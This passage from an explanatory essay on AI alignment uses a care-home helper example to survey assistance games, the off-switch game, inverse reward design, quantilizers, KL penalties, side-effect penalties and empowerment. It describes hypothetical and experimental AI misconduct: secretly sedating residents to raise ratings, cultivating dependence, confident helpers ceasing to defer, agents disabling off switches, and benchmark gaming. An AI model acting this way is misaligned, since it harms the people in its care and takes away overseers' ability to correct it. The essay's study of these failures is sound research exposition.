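A more serious doubt is whether the judges' scores reflect the quality of the advice. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered only 23% of the objective health questions correctly, but its open answers about health scored 88, close to o3's 92. The open questions came from the same medical and nutritional question sets, so one would expect a model that knew so little to give worse advice. Perhaps the open questions were easier, but the judges may also have rewarded a caring tone. Hilliard and colleagues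 had not yet compared their judges with human experts. They also tested single replies, and note that a study would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish on a model's advice.

Newer benchmarks address some of this. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has a simulated user hold long conversations with each model and adapt to its replies. Others, such as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), start from a different idea of the good life.

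Any of these could become a target once developers train for it. This might happen easily with the tangential mark, because it averages only the replies that the judges consider relevant. Suppose ten of a model's replies touch on faith, and five score 40 while the other five score 10, for an average of 25. If the developer trains the model to leave faith out of the five weaker replies, the average rises to 40, though nobody has received better advice. The developer could do this without meaning to cheat, by keeping whichever version scored best. Using secret questions that change every year would make this harder, but it would also make the marking harder for outsiders to check.

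## The view that the objective should stay open and be learned from people

A council that scored Joan on all of VanderWeele's domains would still have to choose the list and the weights before its helper started working with her. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Joan's helper would treat her nine o'clock rating as one piece of evidence about her preferences, along with the supper she left and the call she cut short.

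Russell expects this uncertainty to make a machine safer as well as more useful. A helper that is unsure what Joan wants has a reason to ask her and to let her stop it.

### A game in which only one player knows the score

The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define under the name in their title. A human and a robot share a world. At each step both see its state $s$, both act, and both receive the same reward,

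$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, which stays the same throughout the game. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these as it watches the human act. For Joan, $\theta$ might record how much she values quiet, company and managing on her own. The helper's reward depends on $\theta$ itself and not on what she answers at nine, so it gains nothing by fooling her.

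In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, a machine watches someone and works out which reward would explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it alone. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee could learn to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it help her get what she wants. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if she were alone, but people who want help often go out of their way to teach.

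They illustrate teaching with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this choice at face value would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands her signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Joan might likewise turn down a chat she would have mildly enjoyed, to show the helper that she wants some evenings to herself.

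Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the best joint strategy depends only on the present state and the robot's current beliefs about $\theta$, not on the whole history. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though large ones are still very hard.

### When to ask first

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the paper's game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

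Suppose Joan's wardrobe is still full of her husband's clothes, and the helper could have a charity collect them. The helper thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be relieved, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would be distraught, which is worth −20. If it sends the clothes away without asking, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2.$$

Dropping the idea is worth 0. If the helper asks and Joan judges correctly, she agrees only in the good case, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The whole advantage of asking comes from Joan knowing something the helper doesn't.

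More generally, let $U$ be the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ the chance that the person allows it. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But the robot has to treat her decision as information. If it regarded the off switch as a random event, deferring would never be better than choosing for itself.

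People also misjudge what they want. If Joan gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever answer is right, asking is worth $6 - 14e$. That is 4.6 if she errs one time in ten, and nothing if she errs three times in seven. The advantage also shrinks as the helper becomes more confident:

| Helper's confidence that Joan would be relieved | Act without asking | Ask, if Joan is always right | Ask, if Joan is wrong 10% of the time |
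|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Above about 95%, a helper that expects Joan to err one time in ten gets a better expected result by not asking her.

In practice, she would probably make fewer mistakes about her husband's clothes than about which soup to order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover such cases with a second theorem. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

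$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

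Sometimes a machine should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The same reasoning is more troubling for a resident with early dementia, because the machine itself would be estimating how often she is wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the model so that nature first draws the value of the action, also stresses the balance between the robot's confidence and the person's rationality.

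Designers can't solve the problem by making the helper doubt everything, because a helper with far too much doubt would call Joan about every light bulb. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Reading "provide comfort" as evidence

Asking takes up Joan's time, so the helper should also learn what it can from the instruction it already has. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating a stated objective as evidence about what its author wanted, and interpreting it in light of the situations the author had in mind.

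Let $M$ be those situations, $\hat r$ the objective the designer wrote down and $r^*$ what she really wanted. The robot assumes that

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V(\hat r;\, r^*, M)\big),$$

where $V$ is how good, judged by $r^*$, the behaviour is that $\hat r$ produces in $M$, and $\beta$ is how skilled the designer is. In other words, designers usually write objectives that work well in the cases they are thinking about. Bayes' rule then turns the written objective into probabilities for the various things she might have wanted. If two possible wishes would lead to the same behaviour throughout $M$, the written objective can't tell them apart.

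The council wrote "provide comfort" with lonely evenings, cold flats and missed appointments in mind, and no member pictured a helper that could order sedatives. In the cases they did picture, "make residents comfortable" and "make residents comfortable, but never by drugging them" lead to the same behaviour, so the instruction is not evidence for one over the other. A helper that accounts for this should be unsure about sedatives even though the literal instruction favours them.

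The helper also has to act on its doubt in the right way. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the interpretation that only comfort matters and 10% to the interpretation that sedation is a serious harm. An hour's talk is worth 1 under either interpretation, while a sedative is worth 3 under the first and −10 under the second. The sedative's average value is 1.7, so a helper that chose the highest average would order the sedative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot judge each option by its value under the worst plausible interpretation, and a helper that did this would choose the talk.

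They tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, and she wrote a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. The test map also contained lava, which her reward didn't mention. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one using inverse reward design mostly went round it. In a second test, two sensors had given matching readings for every kind of ground the designer considered but gave conflicting readings for lava, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified. Joan's helper could similarly favour actions that improve both her evening rating and her appetite, which usually rise together but might diverge under sedation.

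In a harder version, the robot had only raw 50-dimensional readings and no label for lava. It still did better than the robot that took its reward literally, though both did worse when the designer had based her reward on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if a robot avoids everything its designer didn't foresee, it will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Joan's helper might never suggest a new choir, because nobody on the council had thought of one. The researchers expect to address this by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also works only if the possibilities the robot considers include something close to what the designer really wants, so a helper with no concept of loneliness couldn't suspect that the council cared about it.

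### Revising the score in time

If an AI system can't find the right objective on its own, people can keep correcting it, though developers usually freeze a model's settings before deploying it. Besides proving theorems about fixed scores, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a designer who can replace the score or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the safest course is to switch it off at once, because the robot could destroy a lot of something unrewarded for a trivial gain in the score. They therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an unrewarded attribute only when doing so raises the score.

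The designer then has to choose what to reward. She computes each attribute's sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i},$$

which is how much her utility rises for each unit of the shared limit that a little more of that attribute uses up. If she rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and those are strictly higher than the rest, then near the present state every efficient gain in the score is also a real gain.

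Take Joan's four attributes, with their squares again limited to a total of 100, and start her at comfort 7, company 1, freedom 5 and skill 5. Her total is 18. Company is scarcest and so has the highest sensitivity, and the council rewards only that. Suppose the helper fills her week with lunch clubs, taking the time entirely from her freedom:

| Company (the score) | Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|
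| 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 4.69 | 18.69 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 18 |

The council should change the score when company and freedom reach about 3.6. If company rises by half a point a month, they will reach that level a little over five months after the start, and by the time of an annual review Joan would be worse off than when the helper arrived.

Improvement is guaranteed only while the robot moves slowly enough to stay near a state that the designer has recently checked. She also has to see every attribute, including the unrewarded ones, and know how much each matters. The council rewarded the evening rating because it couldn't measure much else. Finally, the helper must not interfere with the revisions, so the off-switch result matters here.

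Even then, revision may stop short of the best outcome. When company and freedom are both 3.6, a council that can reward only one attribute no longer has a strict favourite, so the guarantee ends at a total of 19.2, although 20 is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision would lead to the best state if the robot could also hold every unrewarded attribute constant.

Continual revision also falls outside Marklund and colleagues' theorem about fixed scores. They suggest that designers could correct an agent as they watch it work, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave open whether this would be enough to avert catastrophe.

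### Houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved only very small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the human can see the blueprint. They share a reward, gaining one point for every correct block placed or removed and losing one for every mistake.

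A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action by having a neural network predict both the finished house and the human's next move, and a search procedure use those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

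The assistant also saved real players work. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. It also learned from corrections: when it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

In one variant that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the assistant got points only for its own blocks instead of sharing a reward with the human. They warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself. Joan's helper would have the same incentive if the council rewarded it for each task it completed in her flat.

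These results are good evidence that a machine can learn someone's goal while helping with it, at least when the person knows exactly what she wants and her goal doesn't change. They may not apply to Joan, who doesn't know exactly what she wants for the year after a funeral.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a plan for language models but report no results. Each message would be a move, one model would play a person with a task hidden from the assistant, and a second model would read the task description and judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person, and would often do better by asking questions. This suits programming, where the hidden goal can be a set of tests. If the goal were comfort, somebody would have to write many descriptions of what is good for people like Joan to use in training, which is the same difficulty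 the council had originally.

### A helper that has stopped asking

In the off-switch game, the helper defers because it is uncertain, but it becomes less uncertain as it learns. Yudkowsky and other critics of Russell's approach object that a machine that has learned all it can from people no longer has any reason to let them correct it. As the last row of the table shows, a helper that is completely sure of itself and thinks Joan sometimes errs will never ask her.

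Defenders can answer that a machine that really knew what Joan wanted would do her no harm by going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine can know someone's wishes without knowing all the facts. It may be right that Joan wants the wardrobe empty but not know that her sister has hidden some letters in a coat, so it would still have a reason to check its plan with Joan.

A helper that is confident and wrong is a harder case. Suppose Joan sometimes says that she really must sort out those clothes, and the helper assumes that people who want the clothes gone are twice as likely to say this. It starts out 60% confident, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Four such remarks raise the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%, and if it thinks she errs one time in ten, it stops asking. But if widows say this equally often whether or not they are ready, the remarks were not evidence, and its confidence should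 still be 60%.

The safety that comes from uncertainty depends on a correct model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. Designers could have the helper doubt that model as well, but they would have to decide how much, and too much doubt would make the helper useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If the helper could also read Joan's old messages, it might disable its off switch, read them, and then decide for itself.

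### Whether choices show what is good for someone

Other critics object to preferences as the target, however well a machine learns them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be put on a single scale. Joan may be unable to say how much comfort would make up for disloyalty to her husband's memory, and more thought might not help. An assistance game needs a number for each outcome, so it assumes that such an amount exists.

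Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility. They point out that the theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so a lonely resident's wish to keep a neighbour from having other friends would count like any other preference. They would align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

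*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains the argument that comparisons like the council's 1,000 are better understood as judgements that a reply is good of its kind than as the wishes of the person who will receive it. On this account, the raters who preferred the soothing reply were judging what a kind reply looks like, not what Joan wants.

Supporters of assistance games can partly answer this, since $\theta$ doesn't have to stand for passing preferences. It could represent what Joan would want on reflection, or what a good carer would do for her. But her behaviour is then weaker evidence about $\theta$. If she watches television every night, a helper can be fairly sure that she finds it easy, but much less sure that she would endorse it on reflection. A standard for good carers, such as not letting a client become isolated, would help guide the helper when her choices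 reveal little. The helper would still have to know Joan to tell whether she is isolated or simply likes being alone.

### When the helper changes what it is learning about

The assistance game treats $\theta$ as fixed, but ten years of daily conversation would probably change what Joan wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing them.

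Suppose that when the helper arrives, Joan would rate a week of visits from her sister 7 and a week of evenings with the helper 4. The helper could arrange the visits, or it could be so attentive that after a year she rates its company 9 and her sister's 3. Cultivating her attachment scores higher than arranging the visits (9 to 7) if the helper judges each week by what Joan wants at the time, but lower (4 to 7) if it judges by what she wanted at the start.

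Holding the helper to her original preferences would count against changes that do her good. She might rate joining a choir 3 beforehand and 8 after a term, but a helper bound by her first rating would not encourage her to join. Her final preferences are no better as a standard, because the helper influenced them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of judging a system that can change what people want, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

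If designers let $\theta$ change in the model, a helper could predict how its conduct would affect Joan's wishes, but it would still need a rule for deciding which changes to bring about. The council could write down what she wanted before the helper came and ask her every year which changes she is glad about. Her answers would be useful, but after several years of nightly conversation they would partly reflect the helper's influence.

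## The view that a helper should be limited in how hard and how far it optimises

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, Joan's life improved when the helper first raised her comfort, and got worse only because the helper carried on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard their results as a theoretical justification for limiting an AI system's impact, as well as for revising its score. Designers who favour limits think the council can accept a flawed score if the helper pursues it mildly or within bounds. The council then has to know what ordinary behaviour looks like and decide how far from it the helper may go, but it doesn't have to define flourishing, learn what Joan really wants or trust the helper to care what anybody meant.

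### Picking from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, worked out one such limit in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her "quantilizer" starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those of human carers, weighted by how often each occurs. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, $q$. If the council had records of 1,000 evenings with experienced carers and set $q$ at 0.01, the helper would predict the nine o'clock rating for each evening, keep the ten with the highest predictions and copy one of them at random.

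Write $\gamma(a)$ for how often carers take action $a$, and $Q(a)$ for how often the helper takes it. Then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Because this limit applies to every action, the helper's expected harm can't exceed $1/q$ times the carers' level. Suppose carers do something harmful, such as secretly giving a resident a sedative, in 1 of every 100,000 decisions. With $q = 0.01$, the helper does harm in at most 1 of every 1,000. It reaches that rate only if all the harmful actions score in the top 1%, which is quite possible when sedated residents give high ratings.

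At 25 decisions per resident per day, the helper makes ten million decisions a day across the city, so up to 10,000 of them could be harmful. Carers making as many decisions would do harm 100 times. A helper that simply maximised the rating could do harm every time that scored best. The council can lower the limit by choosing a larger $q$, but the helper then gains less. If the predicted ratings of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the figures are:

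| $q$ | Average gain in rating over carers | Most harmful decisions in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100,000 |

Permitted harm increases tenfold with each row, but the gain shrinks from 1.75 points for the first step to 0.70 for the last. On these figures, $q = 0.1$ looks like a better tradeoff than 0.01.

MIRI presents quantilizing as a precise version of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result. A plain satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. Carers hardly ever build maximisers, so a quantilizer that copies carers will hardly ever build one either. This is an advantage over telling the helper to get the average rating above 8, a goal that Bostrom's paperclip argument showed to be less modest than it sounds.

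The guarantee is much weaker against common harms. Suppose one in twenty of a carer's evenings leaves a client slightly more dependent. A hundred times one in twenty is five, and no probability exceeds one, so the helper could do this every evening without violating the guarantee.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose carers talk a client out of an outing one evening in 100, and these evenings get the best ratings because the client stays in and is grateful for the company. A helper that draws from the top 1% each evening will talk the client out of going every time. Among carers who decide each evening independently, the chance of this happening ten evenings in a row is one in $10^{20}$.

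The council could instead have the helper choose among whole ten-year plans, with the limit of 100 times applying to the plan. But if evenings vary independently, the good and bad ones nearly cancel out over ten years, and the best 1% of plans beat the average by only about 0.04 points a night instead of 2.67. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that computing such a policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. But it assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent, which isn't true of Joan's friendships. She would lose little by missing one outing but could lose all her friends by missing a hundred.

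### Three games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what a designer wants into a stated part, $U$, and an unstated part that the system has to pick up from demonstrations. Let $k$ be the most that the unstated part costs on average in the demonstrations, and $c$ the most good it can do in any single case. A quantilizer's expected performance is then at least

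$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $k = 0.01$, $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0$, the council loses at most 1 point through the unstated part. If the unstated part can also do up to 2 points of good, the possible loss rises to 199 points, which makes the guarantee useless on a ten-point scale. This happens because carers may do great unmeasured good on some evenings and great harm on others, and a helper might copy only the harmful evenings. If the unmeasured good has no limit, there is no guarantee.

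Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but was scored for moving right, so an optimiser parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was scored for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it fall over. In the third, a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers outperformed the optimisers on all three.

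The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of the demonstrations. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer hopped substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had only samples of human play and had to approximate the behaviour in the theorem, so these results are better evidence about building a quantilizer than about the idea itself. Building one is still hard. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem.

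### Staying close to a base model

Developers already use a softer limit. After training a language model to predict text, they often penalise it in later training for moving away from that base model. Marklund and colleagues represent this with a baseline mixture of policies, $P_0$, and a new mixture, $P$, chosen to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_\pi P(\pi)\,\hat R(\pi) \;-\; d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

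where $\hat R(\pi)$ is the proxy score that policy $\pi$ can expect. The best mixture multiplies each policy's baseline probability by $e^{\lambda \hat R(\pi)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The helper's three options from one evening, with ratings of 7.4 for a talk, 6.9 for ringing her sister and 9.8 for a sedative, show what happens as $\lambda$ rises:

| $\lambda$ | Talk with Joan | Ring her sister | Sedative |
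|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| 6 | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could never raise the sedative above 0.1%, whereas under this penalty a high enough score can make an action likely however rare it was in the baseline. The change is also abrupt, so a council that tried a setting of 2 and saw mostly pleasant conversations would get little warning of what happens at 6. Neither method will do something that the baseline never does. This matters because Carey proves that a method willing to take actions no demonstrator took has no guaranteed minimum performance.

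Marklund and colleagues show that some optimisation pressure can still be worth having. Their theorem on the information that a safe score requires concerns unlimited optimisation, and they pair it with a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information the score may carry about what the designer wants, however small, there is a score within that limit and a positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value, the best that anyone could expect without information. The result assumes that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

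The reason is easiest to see near $\lambda = 0$. If $R^*(\pi)$ is the real value to expect from policy $\pi$, and $V_\lambda$ the average real value at pressure $\lambda$, then

$$\frac{dV_\lambda}{d\lambda}\bigg|_{\lambda=0} = \text{Cov}_{P_0}(\hat R, R^*).$$

Optimising a little helps whenever the score and the real value tend to rise together across the system's ordinary actions. They don't have to rise together for sedatives, because a helper that optimises only a little will rarely choose them.

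Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some such score exists, so the council's evening rating might not be one. It also doesn't give the right $\lambda$ or the size of the improvement, which could be tiny. The council could get some evidence about its rating by having carers vary what they do and checking whether nurses judge the higher-rated evenings to be better for residents. The first month's correlation is weaker evidence because it came from comparing different residents, not different ways of treating the same resident.

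Developers can also stop training early, so the system has less time to learn how to exploit its score. Marklund and colleagues treat early stopping and the penalty as two ways of limiting how much an agent learns about its environment. The helper would then learn less about what makes Joan answer 10, including some things that would do her good.

### Charging for side effects

A helper can stay close to familiar behaviour and still break something, so other researchers would limit its effect on the world directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its task reward minus a charge,

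$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ a measure of the difference, and $\beta$ the weight of the charge. A robot told to cross a room would then go round a vase, because the second it saves isn't worth the charge for breaking the vase. It would still break eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large.

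Their measure is relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

$R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $x$, and 0 if it can't. Say that Joan's flat has 100 possible states, and her husband's clothes are there in 50 of them. Giving the clothes to charity puts those 50 out of reach and incurs a charge of 0.5, while moving them to the spare room costs nothing because the helper can have them moved back. (A version that counts time would charge a little for the effort.)

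Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, uses a set of goals instead of states to measure the agent's effects. It compares how well the agent could achieve each goal from the actual state and from the baseline, and penalises the agent for the average difference, whether its ability has gone up or down.

Krakovna and colleagues found that the choice of baseline matters a great deal when they tested a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. The obvious baseline is the starting state. In one grid, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating can't be undone, so an agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state, under either measure, took the dish off the belt. By the same logic, the helper would stop Joan from giving away the clothes herself.

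Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline avoids this, because the customer eats in that case too. But it causes a different failure. In another grid, an agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, the helper might get Joan a place at a lunch club, collect its reward and then cancel the place.

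Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is then penalised only once, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by undoing good work. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the failures in all three main test grids. Krakovna and colleagues present this as a bare minimum for safety, not a complete solution, and the exact calculation is too slow for anything much larger than a grid.

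Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe several unsolved problems in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. An agent sometimes needs to undo its own side effects. If it opens the front door to go shopping, it should shut it again, or the wind may knock over a vase. The preferred baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and then gives it no reason to shut the door. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car whose driver does nothing will crash, and a helper that stops controlling the heating in January may leave Joan's flat freezing. If the baseline already includes a disaster, the agent gets no penalty for causing a smaller one.

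The penalty applies to improvements too. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent should remove carbon dioxide from the air if it finds a way to do so with no downside while doing its job, but the penalty would discourage this. Their other example is a chemical plant that is penalised by the weight of its waste, and so would release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. Attainable utility lets designers choose goals that reflect which changes are good, but they can misstate those goals, as they can any other score.

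Setting $\beta$ is hard. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be very small, so a designer who starts high and lowers $\beta$ in steps could go straight from a useless agent to an unsafe one. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for what the designer really wanted. The council has no such score, and if it had one, it could use that score as the objective.

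Even the choice between penalising all changes and penalising only losses involves a trade-off. In a further test, which included an off switch and used the never-acted baseline, agents disabled the switch when they were penalised only for losses of ability, most probably because staying on is a gain, which goes unpenalised. Agents penalised for any change left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this penalty also hinders desirable change.

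### Scoring the act and ending the task

The council could use what Marklund and colleagues call a "deontological" objective, which scores the helper's actions rather than their results. Slipping Joan a sedative would then count as wrong whatever she answers at nine. The council could train the helper to copy carers, have nurses mark each act as good or bad practice, or allow only a short list of acts, such as talking, booking appointments and heating the flat to between 18 and 22 degrees.

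This approach gives up much of what very capable AI could offer. Marklund and colleagues observe that the promise of such AI lies in doing things people don't know how to do, and that a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. A helper that copies carers won't discover a better way to help the bereaved. It will also copy their faults, including those nobody has noticed. And a system can still exploit a score based on its acts. For example, if the council rewards every offer to ring Joan's sister, the helper may offer at three in the morning to raise its score.

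Designers can also shorten the task. A helper that will collect ratings for ten years has a reason to build Joan's attachment to it. If charming her lowers tonight's rating by 0.2 points and raises every later rating by 0.01, the helper makes up the loss after 20 nights and gains about 36 points over the ten years. A helper whose score covers only one week recovers just 0.06 points, so it has no reason to try. MIRI mentions a related idea of Taylor's, in which a quantilizer has to keep its impact low only within a chosen domain. The council might choose Joan's medicines and money as that domain.

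Short tasks remove a helper's reason to encourage dependence, but people can still come to depend on it simply because they enjoy their evenings with it. Short tasks also conflict with Laukkonen and colleagues' wish for a helper that remembers Joan long enough to notice that she has stopped going to choir.

### Giving people more options

Most of these limits tell the helper what to avoid. Empowerment gives it something to aim for that doesn't depend on knowing what Joan wants. Krakovna and colleagues describe empowerment as a measure of an agent's control over its environment, defined as the highest possible mutual information between its actions and the future state:

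$$\max_{p(a)} \; \mathbb{I}(A; S').$$

For Joan, this measures how much of what happens next depends on her choices. If she can reliably bring about any one of eight different weeks, her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If her hip gets worse and only four remain possible, her empowerment falls to 2 bits, and a helper could restore it by arranging transport. A week that comes about by luck, whatever she does, adds nothing. The helper only has to make sure she can either go to choir or stay at home, without deciding which would make her happier. Giving her a sedative would score badly, because she would control very little while asleep.

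Counting options can hide losses. Krakovna and colleagues explain that empowerment can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and adds another, as when it replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. If the helper let Joan's sister, choir and church drop out of her eight possible weeks and added eleven television channels, she would have sixteen and her empowerment would rise to 4 bits. Relative reachability would at least register the three losses. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. That would help, but the council would again need to know what matters to Joan.

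A helper that maximised Joan's empowerment might also talk her out of using her options. She may want to sell the flat or promise her Thursdays to the choir, and either would reduce what she can do later. Her options can come at someone else's expense too, since she gains one if her sister has to come whenever she calls. And if she can do all sixteen things only through the helper, she has become more dependent on it. The council could partly guard against this by counting what she can do on a day when the helper is off.

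### The pressure to loosen the limits

All of these limits make an AI system less useful. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining a system also limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing the risk without losing that value as an important open problem. An operator can easily see the lost value but not the reduced risk. If one supplier offers the council a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ and another offers $q = 0.001$, the second could score about 1.6 points higher at nine o'clock. It might also do up to 100 times as much harm, which the council may not hear about because residents who think they are taking vitamins won't complain. A supplier may therefore lose the contract by keeping the stricter limit, and a council that keeps it may have to explain why the next city's ratings are higher.

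The council could resist this by setting the limit before it sees any ratings, holding every supplier to it, and paying nurses to review decisions at random. At the looser setting, up to 1 decision in 100 could be harmful, and at that rate nurses who reviewed 300 decisions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Carers make 1 harmful decision in 100,000. To show with the same confidence that a helper does no more harm than they do, the nurses would have to review about 300,000 decisions and find no harmful ones. They would also have to look at whole months of Joan's life, because no single decision would show them that she had stopped suggesting outings.

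## The view that people, not designers, should settle what flourishing means

The council can patch its score, measure flourishing with twelve questions or limit how hard the helper tries, but in each case an official still decides, without asking Joan, what is good for her. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is the main error, because a single author chooses one meaning of comfort for 400,000 people who disagree about it. They want the people who live with a system to decide what it aims at, individually where they can and together where they have to share a rule.

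### Why a correct answer would not be enough

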